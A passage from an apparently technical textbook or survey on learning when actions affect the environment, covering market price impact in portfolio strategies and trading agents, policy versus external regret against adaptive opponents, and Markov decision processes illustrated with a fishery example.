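Commissions can still greatly reduce returns, because the best constant rebalanced portfolio incurs them too. When Blum and Kalai charged 2 per cent on all trades in 22 years of New York Stock Exchange data, the very large gains disappeared. Rebalancing less often helped considerably, and they settled on once a month.

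Temporary impact moves the price only while the investor is trading. Ma, Song and colleagues (2012) point out in *Optimal Portfolio Selection under Concave Price Impact* that it is technically equivalent to a kind of transaction cost. It differs from a commission mainly in how it grows with the size of the trade. If the cost grows with the square of the size, splitting an order into ten equal parts reduces the total to a tenth, provided the price recovers between them. If it grows with the square root, the same split about triples the total. Ma and colleagues proved that when costs rise less than proportionally for small trades, as the square root does, an optimal strategy trades only a finite number of times.

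Lasting impact is a bigger change to the model, because today's trade affects tomorrow's prices. Someone who buys a large block of shares over a week pays more on Friday because of what they bought on Monday. The price relatives now depend on the investor's past actions, so the environment is reactive, and the best choice for today alone may lead to a worse result over the week.

The model then needs a state variable, a quantity that carries the effect of past trades forward. In a simple daily version,

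Jₜ = ρJₜ₋₁ + qₜ

where qₜ is the number of shares bought on day t (negative for sales) and ρ is the share of the impact that remains after a day. The observed price is the price that would have prevailed without the investor, plus an amount that depends on Jₜ. Setting ρ to 0 makes the impact temporary, and setting it to 1 makes it permanent. If half the impact disappears every five days, ρ is about 0.87.

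*Stochastic portfolio theory with price impact* (Itkin, 2026) uses a continuous-time model that includes this case. Itkin notes that a slower, power-law decay fits the data better in several studies. With that kind of decay, a single number like Jₜ is no longer enough, and the model has to include the time of each trade.

### Beating the market when trades move it

In stochastic portfolio theory, which Robert Fernholz founded, researchers look for strategies that are certain to beat buying and holding the whole market over a long enough period. These strategies typically sell some of a stock when its price rises and buy more when it falls. When trades do not move prices, such a strategy exists if no single company ever makes up nearly all of the market and prices keep fluctuating enough.

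Itkin shows that beating the market is still possible with price impact, under similar but somewhat stronger conditions. The investor has to trade more slowly in a less liquid market, where trades move prices more, and slower trading makes the gain smaller. Without impact, halving all the strategy's departures from the market portfolio halves its lead over the market, and Itkin expects a similar relationship with impact.

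Itkin also tested two of these strategies on large US stocks, for an investor with $15 billion. Itkin assumed in turn that buying 1 per cent of a stock's average daily volume over a day raised its price by 0, 0.05, 0.10 or 0.15 per cent. In 2016 both strategies beat the market in all four settings. From 2021 to 2025 both did worse than the market even without price impact, as a few technology companies made up more and more of it. Price impact reduced the investor's wealth in every test. The tests left out companies that were delisted or fell below $1 billion in value, which probably made both the strategies and the market look better than they were.

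Wealth also becomes harder to measure. An investor who buys more of a stock pushes up the quoted value of the shares they already own, but that gain disappears when they sell. Itkin therefore compares strategies only after the investor has returned to holding the market portfolio.

These results apply to strategies that set the number of shares to hold and put their profits into the market portfolio. Strategies that set the fraction of wealth to hold in each stock make larger trades as the investor gets richer. Itkin leaves their behaviour under price impact as an open problem, and warns that the equations may break down in finite time once wealth is large enough. The open problem includes constant rebalanced portfolios, the benchmark in Cover's theory.

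### Trading agents trained on recorded prices

Reinforcement learning can handle environments that react to an agent's actions, but an agent that trains on a recording of past prices is in a passive environment. Its trades change only its own balance.

Jiang, Xu and Liang (2017), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for the Financial Portfolio Management Problem*, trained neural networks to divide money among Bitcoin and eleven other cryptocurrencies every half hour. They assumed that the agent had too little capital to influence the market, which let them evaluate different sequences of actions on the same stretch of history. They called this a major advantage. They also argued that the agent could use a discount factor of 0, so that it considers only the current period's reward. This is not quite exact, because they charged a commission of 0.25 per cent and today's portfolio affects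 tomorrow's fee.

To account for the commission, Jiang and colleagues included the previous portfolio in the agent's state. They left out the agent's total wealth because they considered it negligible compared with the market. The agent therefore invests the same fraction of its wealth in each asset whether it has a thousand dollars or a billion, and cannot learn to trade more cautiously as it gets richer.

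In tests on past prices, the agents at least quadrupled their money in 50 days. At that rate, $10,000 would become about $250 million in a year. All cryptocurrencies together were worth only $102 billion at the time, so an agent this successful would soon be trading enough to move prices, contrary to the assumption. Jiang and colleagues recognised that the prices of small cryptocurrencies are easy to move, and expected that trading programs would eventually learn to profit from their own effect on prices.

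More recent systems make the same assumption. *SAMP-HDRL* (Ren, Abudurexiti and colleagues, 2025) sorts US stocks into two groups and uses several cooperating agents to divide money within and between them. It charges a transaction cost of 0.1 per cent but assumes, citing Jiang and colleagues, that trading doesn't influence prices. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books* (2026) trains agents that continually offer to buy and sell. The simulator matches these offers with recorded orders, but the recorded traders never change their prices or withdraw in response. The paper acknowledges that this assumes negligible price impact. One other learning agent in the simulation does respond, which partly remedies the problem.

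Other researchers replace the recording with a simulated market. In *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* (2025), a large order uses up the best available offers, and simulated traders react to the orders still waiting. *Reinforcement Learning in Queue-Reactive Models* (2025) also includes both effects. The agent can then learn from the consequences of its trades, but those consequences are only as realistic as the simulated traders' behavior.

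A simpler fix is to keep the recorded prices and add a formula for market impact. In *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments*, Abbade and Costa (2026) trained five standard algorithms on NASDAQ 100 stocks, once with a flat fee of 0.1 per cent and once with costs that rise with the size of the trade. Their model also includes a price shift that halves every five trading days.

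The change made the biggest difference to the TD3 algorithm with its default settings. Under the flat fee, TD3 traded 19 per cent of its portfolio a day, at a daily cost of $200,000. With the impact model it traded 1 per cent a day and paid $8,000, while its total return in the test fell only from 22 to 18 per cent. The impact model also changed which algorithm looked best. After tuning, the PPO algorithm had the highest return under the flat fee, at 34 per cent, but with the impact model PPO earned 25 per cent and TD3 earned 30 per cent.

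### When the assumption is accurate

Jiang and colleagues defend the assumption as nearly true when trading volume is high enough, and they chose the most heavily traded cryptocurrencies for this reason. A rule of thumb in Abbade and Costa makes it possible to check such a claim. In many empirical studies, an order for Q shares moves the price by a fraction of roughly

Y σ √(Q/V)

where V is the average daily volume, σ is the typical daily price movement, and Y is a constant between about 0.5 and 1. Take a stock with $1 billion of trades a day, a σ of 2 per cent, and Y = 1. An order for $10,000 moves the price by about 0.006 per cent, which an investor can safely ignore. An order for $100 million moves it by about 0.6 per cent, more than many strategies can expect to earn on a trade.

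Large investors are sometimes less constrained than such figures suggest. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) cites data on institutional trades in which some established strategies cost less to carry out, and worked with more money, than pessimistic cost models imply. It recommends that studies report how results change with the investor's size. Size matters relative to the market. *Rebalancing with Linear and Quadratic Costs* (Liu, Muhle-Karbe and Weber, 2014) models an investor whose wealth rises and falls with the value of the whole market, and assumes that impact shrinks as that value rises. This keeps the investor's long-run behaviour stable. The investor in the worked example lacks this stabilising effect because their wealth grows while the market stays the same size.

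The assumption gets weaker as an agent's influence grows, both because its own orders move prices and because other traders react to them. *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Finance* (2025) notes that very large volumes often set off other institutions' momentum strategies, which buy what is rising and sell what is falling. The price then moves further than a simulation based on past trades would predict.

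Small investors can also move prices when many of them make the same trade. Zhu and Cai warn that a signal that is profitable in simulation may stop working when many investors adopt it. If 10,000 copies of one trading program each buy $10,000 of the same stock on the same day, their orders add up to the $100 million order above, even though each copy could correctly calculate that its own order barely affects the price.

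Tests on recorded prices do not reveal any of this. If a test assumes zero price impact and proportional costs, a strategy earns the same percentage return on $1,000 as on $10 billion, so the test cannot show at what size the strategy would stop working.

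## Regret when the environment responds to the learner

Like a test on recorded prices, external regret ignores how events would have changed if the learner had chosen differently. This matters for the airline in de Farias and Megiddo's *Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoffs for Experts Algorithms in Reactive Environments*, because the airline's prices can change the market it will face later.

### The prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat

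In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each earns 3 points, and if both defect, each earns 1. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns 0. A player always earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

Suppose a learner plays 100 rounds against tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the learner's previous move. A learner who always defects earns 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other 99, for a total of 104, while one who always cooperates earns 3 points per round, for a total of 300.

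The defector's external regret is calculated against tit-for-tat's recorded moves, which are one cooperation followed by 99 defections. Against those moves, constant cooperation would have earned only 3 points, compared with 104 for constant defection. Defection is therefore the best fixed choice, and the external regret is zero. Policy regret is the total the best fixed choice would have earned if played from the start, with tit-for-tat responding to it, minus the learner's total. Constant cooperation would have earned 300 points, so the defector's policy regret is 300 − 104 = 196.

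| Learner's choice in every round | Points earned | Best fixed choice against the recorded moves | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect | 104 | 104 (defect) | 0 | 196 |
| Cooperate | 300 | 500 (defect) | 200 | 0 |

The two measures rank the learners in opposite order. External regret compares the cooperator with a player who defects 100 times while tit-for-tat keeps cooperating, which could never happen. The most anyone can earn against tit-for-tat in 100 rounds is 302 points, by cooperating 99 times and defecting in the last round.

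Algorithms that keep external regret low learn to defect, because defection would have earned at least 1 point more per round than cooperation whatever moves the other player made. After 100 rounds of exponential weights, with the learning rate given earlier and payoffs scaled to between 0 and 1, cooperation has less than a hundredth of defection's weight. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* that when both players keep external regret low, their average play converges to mutual defection. Two tit-for-tat players would cooperate throughout, but their external regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

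### Two definitions of regret

The general definition of policy regret comes from Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*. They let the loss in round t depend on all the learner's actions so far and write it as a function ℓₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) with values between 0 and 1. In the prisoner's dilemma, a payoff of 5 becomes a loss of 0 and a payoff of 0 becomes a loss of 1. For a learner who plays a₁, …, a_T, the two kinds of regret are

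external regret = max over b of Σₜ [ℓₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, aₜ) − ℓₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, b)]

policy regret = max over b of Σₜ [ℓₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, aₜ) − ℓₜ(b, …, b, b)]

If the learner chooses at random, both definitions use expected losses. They differ only in the last term, where external regret replaces the learner's current action but keeps its past actions, while policy regret replaces both. In a passive environment, the loss depends only on the current action, so the two regrets are equal.

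In a reactive environment, the learner's actions affect the benchmark for external regret. A learner can therefore reduce external regret by lowering its own losses or by raising those of the alternatives. Arora, Dekel and Tewari describe an algorithm that finds an action that always leads the adversary to assign a loss of 1 to every action in the next round. If the algorithm keeps playing that action, it incurs the maximum loss in almost every round. Every alternative would incur the same loss on the same record, so external regret stops growing. They write that the algorithm is "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad." The constant defector similarly reduces cooperation's total against the recorded moves from 300 points to 3.

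### Why no algorithm can always succeed

Low policy regret is a better goal, but no algorithm can guarantee it against every adversary. Arora, Dekel and Tewari prove this with an adversary that punishes the learner forever for its first action.

Suppose the learner has N possible actions, with N at least 2. Whatever algorithm it uses, it picks some action y first with a probability p of at least 1/N. The adversary knows the algorithm, though not its random choices, and sets the first round's loss to 0. If the first action was y, the loss is 1 in every later round, whatever the learner does. Otherwise, the loss is 0 in every later round.

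The learner's expected loss over T rounds is p(T − 1). Playing any action other than y from the start would have led to zero loss, so policy regret is at least (T − 1)/N. It grows in proportion to T, so the regret per round does not shrink towards zero. With two actions and 1,000 rounds, policy regret is at least 499.5. External regret is zero because, given the actions the learner actually played, all actions have the same loss in any given round.

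This can happen even when the other player is not hostile. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) describes a game in which a learner repeatedly chooses between two actions with a partner of unknown type. One type of partner helps the learner earn 2 points a round as long as the learner plays the first action. After a single deviation, that partner switches permanently to a safe move that gives the learner 1 point a round. The other type does the same for the second action. A learner who knew the partner's type would average 2 points a round, but without that knowledge the best average it can guarantee is 1.5, by choosing an action with a coin toss and keeping to it.

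An adversary with a long memory can also exploit a particular algorithm. For example, it can copy the calculations of Exp3, the bandit version of exponential weights, and set each action's loss equal to the probability that Exp3 gives that action. Exp3 then keeps shifting probability away from the actions it is most likely to choose. With N actions, each probability converges to 1/N, so the total loss over T rounds grows in proportion to T. Arora, Dekel and Tewari note that playing any one action throughout would make the loss per round shrink towards zero.

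### Holding each action for a block of rounds

The proof depends on an adversary with unlimited memory. An adversary with memory m sets the loss according to the current action and the m actions before it. A passive environment has m = 0 and tit-for-tat has m = 1. Arora, Dekel and Tewari show that when m is bounded, a simple change to an ordinary bandit algorithm keeps policy regret low. The modified algorithm picks an action, plays it for a block of τ rounds, and treats the block's average loss as the loss from a single round.

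The next table gives the learner's average payoff against tit-for-tat for blocks of one round and blocks of ten.

| Length of block and learner's previous action | Average if the learner defects | Average if the learner cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 round, after cooperating | 5 | 3 |
| 1 round, after defecting | 1 | 0 |
| 10 rounds, after cooperating | 1.4 | 3 |
| 10 rounds, after defecting | 1 | 2.7 |

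Defection always looks better than cooperation in single rounds, but the order always reverses in blocks of ten, because only the first round of each block still reflects the learner's previous action. Blocks of three rounds are enough to reverse it.

The general proof works the same way. Suppose the original algorithm's external regret over J rounds is at most R(J), even against an adaptive adversary. Applied to blocks, this guarantee compares the learner with someone who has the same past but plays a fixed action b for the current block. During the first m rounds of the block, the adversary still remembers earlier actions, so b's losses may differ from those of someone who had always played b. After that the adversary remembers only b, and the losses are identical. The external regret over blocks therefore differs from policy regret by at most m per block, and

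policy regret ≤ τ·R(T/τ) + mT/τ + τ

The first term multiplies the algorithm's regret by τ, since each block contains τ rounds. The second term covers the first m rounds of every block, and the third covers any rounds left over at the end.

If R(J) is of order J^q, the first term is of order T^q·τ^(1 − q). Longer blocks increase this term and reduce the second. The two terms balance when τ is of order T^((1 − q)/(2 − q)), which gives policy regret of order T^(1/(2 − q)). For bandits q is 1/2, so blocks of about T^(1/3) rounds give policy regret of order T^(2/3). The learner can use this method without knowing m, though the bound increases in proportion to m + 1.

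Arora, Dekel and Tewari use R(J) = √(7JN ln N) for Exp3. With this bound, a learner that plays a million rounds against tit-for-tat in blocks of 47 has an expected policy regret of at most about 213,000 points, or 0.21 per round. It therefore averages at least 2.79 points per round, compared with 3 for constant cooperation and about 1 for constant defection. Over 100 rounds, the bound is more than the 300 points that constant cooperation would earn, so it guarantees nothing.

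### Why learning is slower

External regret in bandit problems is of order √T, which is much smaller than T^(2/3) in long runs. In 2012, no one knew whether a better method could reduce the T^(2/3) rate to √T.

*Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (2013) describes an adversary that remembers only the learner's previous action and adds a loss of 1 whenever the learner changes action. It doesn't otherwise respond to the learner. A bandit learner has to switch between actions to compare them, so it incurs extra loss to get information. *Bandits with Switching Costs* (2013) proved that any algorithm's regret, including these switching losses, is then at least of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors.

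In *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs*, Gan (2026) found that the exact rate for a fixed number of actions is (T/ln T)^(2/3), so simple blocks are slightly worse than optimal. To get more information from each switch, Gan's algorithm switches at random times within each block and gives more weight to losses observed just before and after a switch.

A learner that sees the losses of all actions can achieve regret of order √T despite switching costs. But full feedback isn't enough against every adversary with a memory of one round. Feng and Loh (2018), in *Online learning with graph-structured feedback against adaptive adversaries*, proved a lower bound of T^(2/3)/(500 log₂ T) even in this setting. In their construction, the loss in each round is a delayed loss from the previous action plus a penalty for switching. The learner sees the loss for every current action, but these losses differ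 only in the switching penalty, and it never finds out what loss a different previous action would have caused.

### The Strategic Experts Algorithm

Blocks of a fixed length work only if they are longer than the adversary's memory. An earlier algorithm avoids this problem by making its blocks longer over time. It comes from de Farias and Megiddo, in *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment*, and chooses among a set of strategies, which they call experts. For each expert e it records Nₑ, the number of phases in which it has followed that expert, and Mₑ, the expert's average payoff in those phases. Both start at zero. Phase i has four steps:

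1. With probability 1/i, explore by picking an expert at random. Otherwise, pick the expert with the highest Mₑ, breaking ties at random.
2. Add 1 to Nₑ for the chosen expert.
3. Follow that expert for Nₑ rounds and calculate the average payoff R over those rounds.
4. Add 2(R − Mₑ)/(Nₑ + 1) to Mₑ, and go to the next phase.

The fraction in the last step keeps Mₑ equal to the average payoff per round. An expert's first N phases contain 1 + 2 + … + N = N(N + 1)/2 rounds. The latest phase contributes N of them, a share of 2/(N + 1).

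The algorithm credits an expert only with payoffs it actually earned, whereas exponential weights with full feedback also counts what the expert would have earned against the same opponent moves. Suppose one expert always cooperates, another always defects, and the opponent plays tit-for-tat. If every cooperative phase follows a defection, the first cooperative phase earns 0, the second earns 0 and then 3, and the third earns 0, 3 and 3. Cooperation's average payoff per round rises from 0 to 1 to 1.5 and approaches 3 as the phases get longer. Defection's average falls towards 1, so the algorithm ends up cooperating.

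This can take a long time. If the algorithm defects in the first phase, it usually tries cooperation only when it explores. In the first 227 phases, which take roughly 25,000 rounds, it explores about six times on average, and about half of those explorations select cooperation. In their later paper, de Farias and Megiddo show that exploring with probability 1/i can require a number of phases that grows exponentially with the desired precision. A probability that falls more slowly, such as 1/√i, reduces this to polynomial growth. Using 1/√i would give about 29 explorations in the same 227 phases.

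*Defensive Universal Learning with Experts* also has the learner follow its chosen expert for longer and longer periods, but the set of experts is infinite and includes every program a universal computer can run. This brings the method closer to what a general-purpose agent needs, because a designer doesn't have to select the strategies in advance.

### Flexible opponents

Against any opponent, the Strategic Experts Algorithm earns a long-run average payoff at least as high as the best average any expert achieved in the phases when the algorithm followed it. This guarantee does not cover what an expert would have earned if the learner had followed it from the beginning. A guarantee of that kind would require an opponent whose reaction to the learner's earlier mistakes wears off.

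de Farias and Megiddo call an opponent flexible with respect to an expert e if there is a long-run value μₑ that does not depend on the past. More precisely, after any history, the average payoff from following e for the next s rounds must differ from μₑ by an expected amount of at most c/s^r, for some constants c and r > 1/4. Tit-for-tat meets this condition. After any history, the average from cooperating is within 3/s of 3, and the average from defecting is within 4/s of 1. If the opponent is flexible with respect to every expert, the algorithm's long-run average is at least the highest μₑ, with probability 1.

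They use the game of matching pennies to show why a condition like this is necessary. The learner and the opponent each choose heads or tails. The learner loses 1 if the choices match and wins 1 if they differ. The opponent has a secret sequence of, say, 20 choices and plays at random for the first 20 rounds. If the learner plays exactly that sequence in those rounds, the opponent plays tails forever after, and the learner can win every remaining round by playing heads. Otherwise the opponent keeps playing at random, and no strategy averages more than 0.

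Suppose that for each possible sequence there is an expert who plays it and then always chooses heads. One of these experts would average almost 1 point per round. But there are 2²⁰ sequences, about a million, and the opponent's first 20 moves reveal nothing about which one is correct. The learner has only one chance to guess, and memory and computing power don't help because the information isn't available until after the guess.

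Flexibility also excludes some ordinary opponents. Loftin and Oliehoek consider fictitious play, a learning rule that chooses the best response to the overall frequencies of the other player's past moves. In a game where both players want to choose the same action, a partner who uses this rule adjusts more slowly as the game goes on. After 1,000 rounds of one action, the learner may have to play the other action more than 1,000 times before the partner changes. The time needed to test an action therefore depends on the history of play, which flexibility does not allow.

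The paper's main theorem shows that a learner can do worse than the best fixed action even when its mistakes are eventually reversible. The theorem assumes only that each fixed action has the same long-run average payoff after every history, with no limit on how long the average takes to settle. In a game with N ≥ 3 actions, where the learner earns 1 point for matching its partner and 0 otherwise, every learning algorithm has some partner of this kind with which its average payoff can fall short of the best fixed action's by almost ½((N − 2)/N)². For ten actions, that is 0.32 points per round. The partner does this by making each test take longer than the last.

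A learner can instead accept a lower standard. In their second paper, de Farias and Megiddo define an expert's value as the average payoff it can secure no matter what happened before. They can then guarantee the learner that value without assuming that the effects of every mistake are temporary. But if one wrong move permanently reduces the available payoff from 2 points to 1, the learner is guaranteed only 1.

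### Keeping both kinds of regret low

Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) show in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* that in some environments no sequence of actions keeps both policy regret and external regret low. Low policy regret therefore does not guarantee low external regret, even though policy regret is the more demanding idea.

A version of their example has two actions, wait and grab. If the learner waited in both of the previous two rounds, waiting again gives a reward of ½ and grabbing gives 1. Otherwise, both actions give 0.

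| Actions over 300 rounds | Total payoff | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always wait | 149 | 149 | 0 |
| Wait, wait, grab, and repeat | 100 | 0 | 49 |

A learner with low external regret has to grab at almost every opportunity, because grabbing would have given a higher payoff in the recorded rounds. But each grab makes the next two rounds worthless, so the learner's total payoff can't be much more than T/3. Always waiting earns about T/2, so the learner's policy regret is at least about T/6. A learner with low policy regret has to wait in nearly every round, which makes its external regret about T/2.

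Arora, Dinitz and colleagues found no such conflict when both players use stable algorithms with low external regret. An algorithm is stable if changing the opponent's last m moves has little effect on its choices. Exponential weights and Exp3 are both stable, and for each of them these effects add up to order m√T over T rounds. Each player barely reacts to the other's recent moves, so each faces an almost passive environment over short periods.

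This result is limited because, for long games, the paper's definition of policy regret compares the player's outcome with what would have happened if the player had switched to a fixed action only for the last m rounds. Two exponential-weights players can therefore settle into mutual defection and still have low policy regret, because a few rounds of cooperation would not have changed the other player's behaviour. Tit-for-tat responds fully to the previous move, so it is not stable and the theorem doesn't apply to it.

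Liu and colleagues criticise the stability assumption for excluding the responsive opponents that make repeated games interesting. They propose a measure that compares the learner with strategies that respond to the history, such as tit-for-tat. Without restrictions, this regret can also grow in proportion to T. They show that avoiding this requires limits on how much the comparison strategy changes over time and on how strongly both sides' behaviour depends on the distant past.

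### Policy regret in partially observable games

The results so far are about choosing among a few actions or given strategies. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) extends policy regret to games with a hidden state, as in a POMDP, and an opponent who also acts. The game consists of T episodes of H steps each. The opponent chooses its strategy for each episode in response to the learner's policies in the last m episodes, including the current one. Policy regret compares the learner with the best single policy, given how the opponent would respond if the learner always used it.

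Arora proves that policy regret of order √T is possible, up to logarithmic factors. The main assumptions are:

- The opponent's memory is bounded, and its rule for responding never changes.
- The response is smooth, so a small change in the learner's policy, as it would appear to the opponent, changes the opponent's behaviour only slightly.
- Short sequences of observations contain enough information to distinguish between possible models of the game.

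Without smoothness, an opponent could reward one exact policy and respond badly to all similar ones, so the learner would learn nothing from trying a policy close to the rewarded one. Arora cites a counterexample by Sang and Nguyen-Tang in which, without such a condition, low policy regret is impossible even though the opponent has bounded memory and follows a fixed rule.

The algorithm keeps all the models that fit the data almost as well as the best one. It picks the policy with the highest expected reward under the most favourable of these models, plays it for m − 1 episodes while the opponent adjusts, and discards the data from those episodes. It then continues with the same policy for up to 2, 4, 8 and so on episodes, but stops early if the results contradict the chosen model. Early stopping is essential because, with a fixed schedule, the algorithm can commit to a bad policy for so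 long that its expected regret is at least T/4.

*Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) explains that when the opponent remembers earlier policies, each change of policy adds a roughly constant amount to the regret. Arora's algorithm changes policy rarely enough to keep regret of order √T. This is consistent with the T^(2/3) lower bound for bandits, which comes from losses that can change arbitrarily from round to round. Here the game and the opponent's rule stay the same, so data from early episodes remain useful.

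No algorithm can improve on the √T rate in general. Arora proves this with a game that has d possible routes, one of which yields a reward slightly more often than the others. The state is fully visible and the opponent always does the same thing, but finding the best route is still an ordinary bandit problem. For any algorithm, some game of this kind gives expected policy regret of at least order √(dT). Under Arora's assumptions, an opponent that responds to the learner therefore does not make regret grow at a faster rate than in a passive bandit problem.

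The result also covers opponents whose memory fades gradually, like the price impact in the earlier trading model. If the influence of past policies shrinks by 10 per cent per episode and the game lasts 10,000 episodes, the learner has to wait about 100 episodes after each policy change.

These guarantees cover only the amount of experience the learner needs, so the computation may still be infeasible. Finding the best policy in a POMDP is intractable in general even when the model is known, and this algorithm also has to search over models. It must start with a class of models that includes the true game and the opponent's true response rule, and with a limit on how long the opponent remembers.

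## Markov decision processes and delayed consequences

Tit-for-tat copies the learner's previous move, so a learner who remembers that one move knows everything about the past that affects the future. A Markov decision process extends this idea to any environment whose current state contains all such information. The agent's actions change the state, and the state determines what rewards the agent can get later.

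### States, actions and transitions

An MDP has five parts:

- a set of states
- a set of actions available in each state
- transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a), which give the chance of moving to state s′ after action a in state s
- a reward function R(s, a), the expected reward for action a in state s
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1

Suppose someone owns a fishery whose stock is either healthy or depleted at the start of each year. The owner has two choices in each state.

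| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Harvest | 10 | Depleted |
| Healthy | Light catch | 4 | Healthy |
| Depleted | Harvest | 2 | Depleted |
| Depleted | Rest | 0 | Healthy or Depleted, with probability 1/2 each |

The discount factor is 0.9, so a reward next year counts for nine tenths as much as the same reward now. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, also interprets this number to mean that the interaction has a one-in-ten chance of ending at each step. For example, the owner might lose the fishing licence.

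An MDP must have the Markov property. Once the current state sₜ and action aₜ are given, the rest of the history hₜ makes no difference to the probabilities of the next state and reward:

P(s′, r | hₜ, aₜ) = P(s′, r | sₜ, aₜ)

In the fishery, a year of rest restores a depleted stock with probability 1/2, whether the stock has been depleted for one year or thirty. If the fish needed two years of rest in a row, the two states would not be enough, because the owner would also have to know whether the stock was rested last year. A third state, "depleted but rested last year", would solve the problem. Murphy notes that enlarging the state always works in principle, but a state that includes the entire past never repeats.

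### The value of a state

The value of a state under a policy is the expected discounted total of all rewards from that state on. The total from step t splits into the first reward and everything after it:

rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + … = rₜ + γ(rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + …)

The bracket is the discounted total from the next step on. Taking expected values gives the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. For a policy that takes action π(s) in state s, it is

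V(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′)

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. There is one equation for each state, so a fishery with two states needs two.

For an owner who always harvests, the depleted state satisfies V(D) = 2 + 0.9V(D), which gives V(D) = 20. A healthy stock yields 10 and is then depleted, so V(H) = 10 + 0.9 × 20 = 28.

Another owner takes a light catch when the stock is healthy and rests it when it is depleted. Then V(H) = 4 + 0.9V(H), which gives 40. From the depleted state,

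V(D) = 0 + 0.9 × (½ × 40 + ½ × V(D))

so V(D) = 18/0.55, or about 32.7. These values are plain discounted totals. Multiplying them by 1 − γ puts them on the scale of a single reward, so 28 corresponds to 2.8 a year and 40 to 4 a year.

| When healthy | When depleted | Value from Healthy | Value from Depleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | Harvest | 28 | 20 |
| Harvest | Rest | 37.9 | 31.0 |
| Light catch | Harvest | 40 | 20 |
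| Light catch | Rest | 40 | 32.7 |

The policy in the last row does at least as well as the others from both states, so the owner can choose it without knowing the starting state. Every MDP with finitely many states and actions has a policy that is optimal from every starting state and needs neither randomness nor any memory beyond the current state.

### The Bellman optimality equation

Comparing all policies is practical only in very small problems. With two actions in each of 20 states, there are already more than a million. Bellman's method avoids the comparison by working with the optimal value V*(s), the most that any policy can earn from state s. It satisfies

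V*(s) = max over a of [R(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V*(s′)]

To check that 40 and 32.7 are the optimal values, the owner computes the right-hand side for each action:

- Healthy: a light catch gives 4 + 0.9 × 40 = 40, and harvesting gives 10 + 0.9 × 32.7 ≈ 39.5.
- Depleted: resting gives 0.9 × (½ × 40 + ½ × 32.7) ≈ 32.7, and harvesting gives 2 + 0.9 × 32.7 ≈ 31.5.

In both states, the policy's action has the highest value. The margin is small when the stock is healthy. Harvesting brings in 6 more this year, but a depleted stock is worth about 7.3 less than a healthy one, or about 6.5 less after a year's discounting.

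This check shows that no strategy, even one that uses the whole history, can earn more than V* in expectation. Whatever the owner does in any year, the expected reward plus 0.9 times the expected value of the next state is at most V* of the current state. So after n years, the expected discounted rewards so far, plus 0.9ⁿ times the expected value of the state reached, add up to at most V* of the starting state. The last term approaches zero as n grows, so the expected discounted rewards alone cannot exceed that limit. From a healthy stock, even an elaborate plan such as harvesting every seventh year cannot earn more than 40.

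The best policy depends on the discount factor γ. If γ is below 1/2, the owner should always harvest. If it is between 1/2 and 6/7, the owner should harvest a healthy stock and rest a depleted one. The light catch is worthwhile only when γ is above 6/7. A discount factor of 6/7 corresponds to a return of about 17 per cent a year on other investments. An owner who can earn more than that elsewhere would do better to take the large harvest and invest the proceeds.

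### Value iteration

The optimality equation has the unknown values on both sides. Value iteration solves it by starting from a guess, such as zero for every state, and repeatedly putting the current estimate Vₖ into the right-hand side:

Vₖ₊₁(s) = max over a of [R(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) Vₖ(s′)]

In the fishery this gives the following estimates. The last two columns show the actions that achieve the maximum.

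| Iteration | Healthy | Depleted | Best action when healthy | Best action when depleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | Harvest | Harvest |
| 2 | 13 | 5.4 | Light catch | Rest |
| 3 | 15.7 | 8.28 | Light catch | Rest |
| 10 | 28.4 | 21.1 | Light catch | Rest |
| 50 | 39.8 | 32.6 | Light catch | Rest |

When the first guess is zero, Vₖ is the most the owner can expect to earn with k years left. The owner has no reason to spare the stock in the final year, but can expect to earn more by conserving it when two or more years are left.

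The estimates converge from any starting guess. Suppose the current estimate is wrong by at most e in every state. The right-hand side uses 0.9 times an average of these estimates, so its error for each action is at most 0.9e. Taking the maximum over actions cannot make the error larger. Each iteration therefore shrinks the largest possible error by a tenth. In this example, both estimates are within 0.01 of the true values after 77 iterations, although the policy was already right after two.

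Policy iteration instead works on policies directly. It computes the values of the current policy, then switches to any action that looks better according to those values. Under constant harvesting, the values are 28 and 20. Taking one light catch first and then harvesting as before gives 4 + 0.9 × 28 = 29.2, which is better than 28. Resting a depleted stock for one year and then harvesting gives 0.9 × (½ × 28 + ½ × 20) = 21.6, which is better than 20. Making both changes produces the optimal policy, and the next round changes nothing. Murphy explains that the method always finishes because each round improves the policy and there are only finitely many policies.

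### Investment and the constant harvester

An owner who rests a depleted stock gives up a certain 2 this year for an even chance of a healthy stock next year, which is worth 0.9 × ½ × 7.3, or about 3.3. In some problems, nearly every action is valuable only for the rewards it makes possible later. Murphy describes a short corridor in which an agent earns 1 for reaching the goal at one end and nothing for any other move. With γ = 0.9, stepping towards the goal from the middle is worth 0.9, because one more step then earns the reward. A myopic agent in the middle would value both directions equally, since neither gives an immediate reward.

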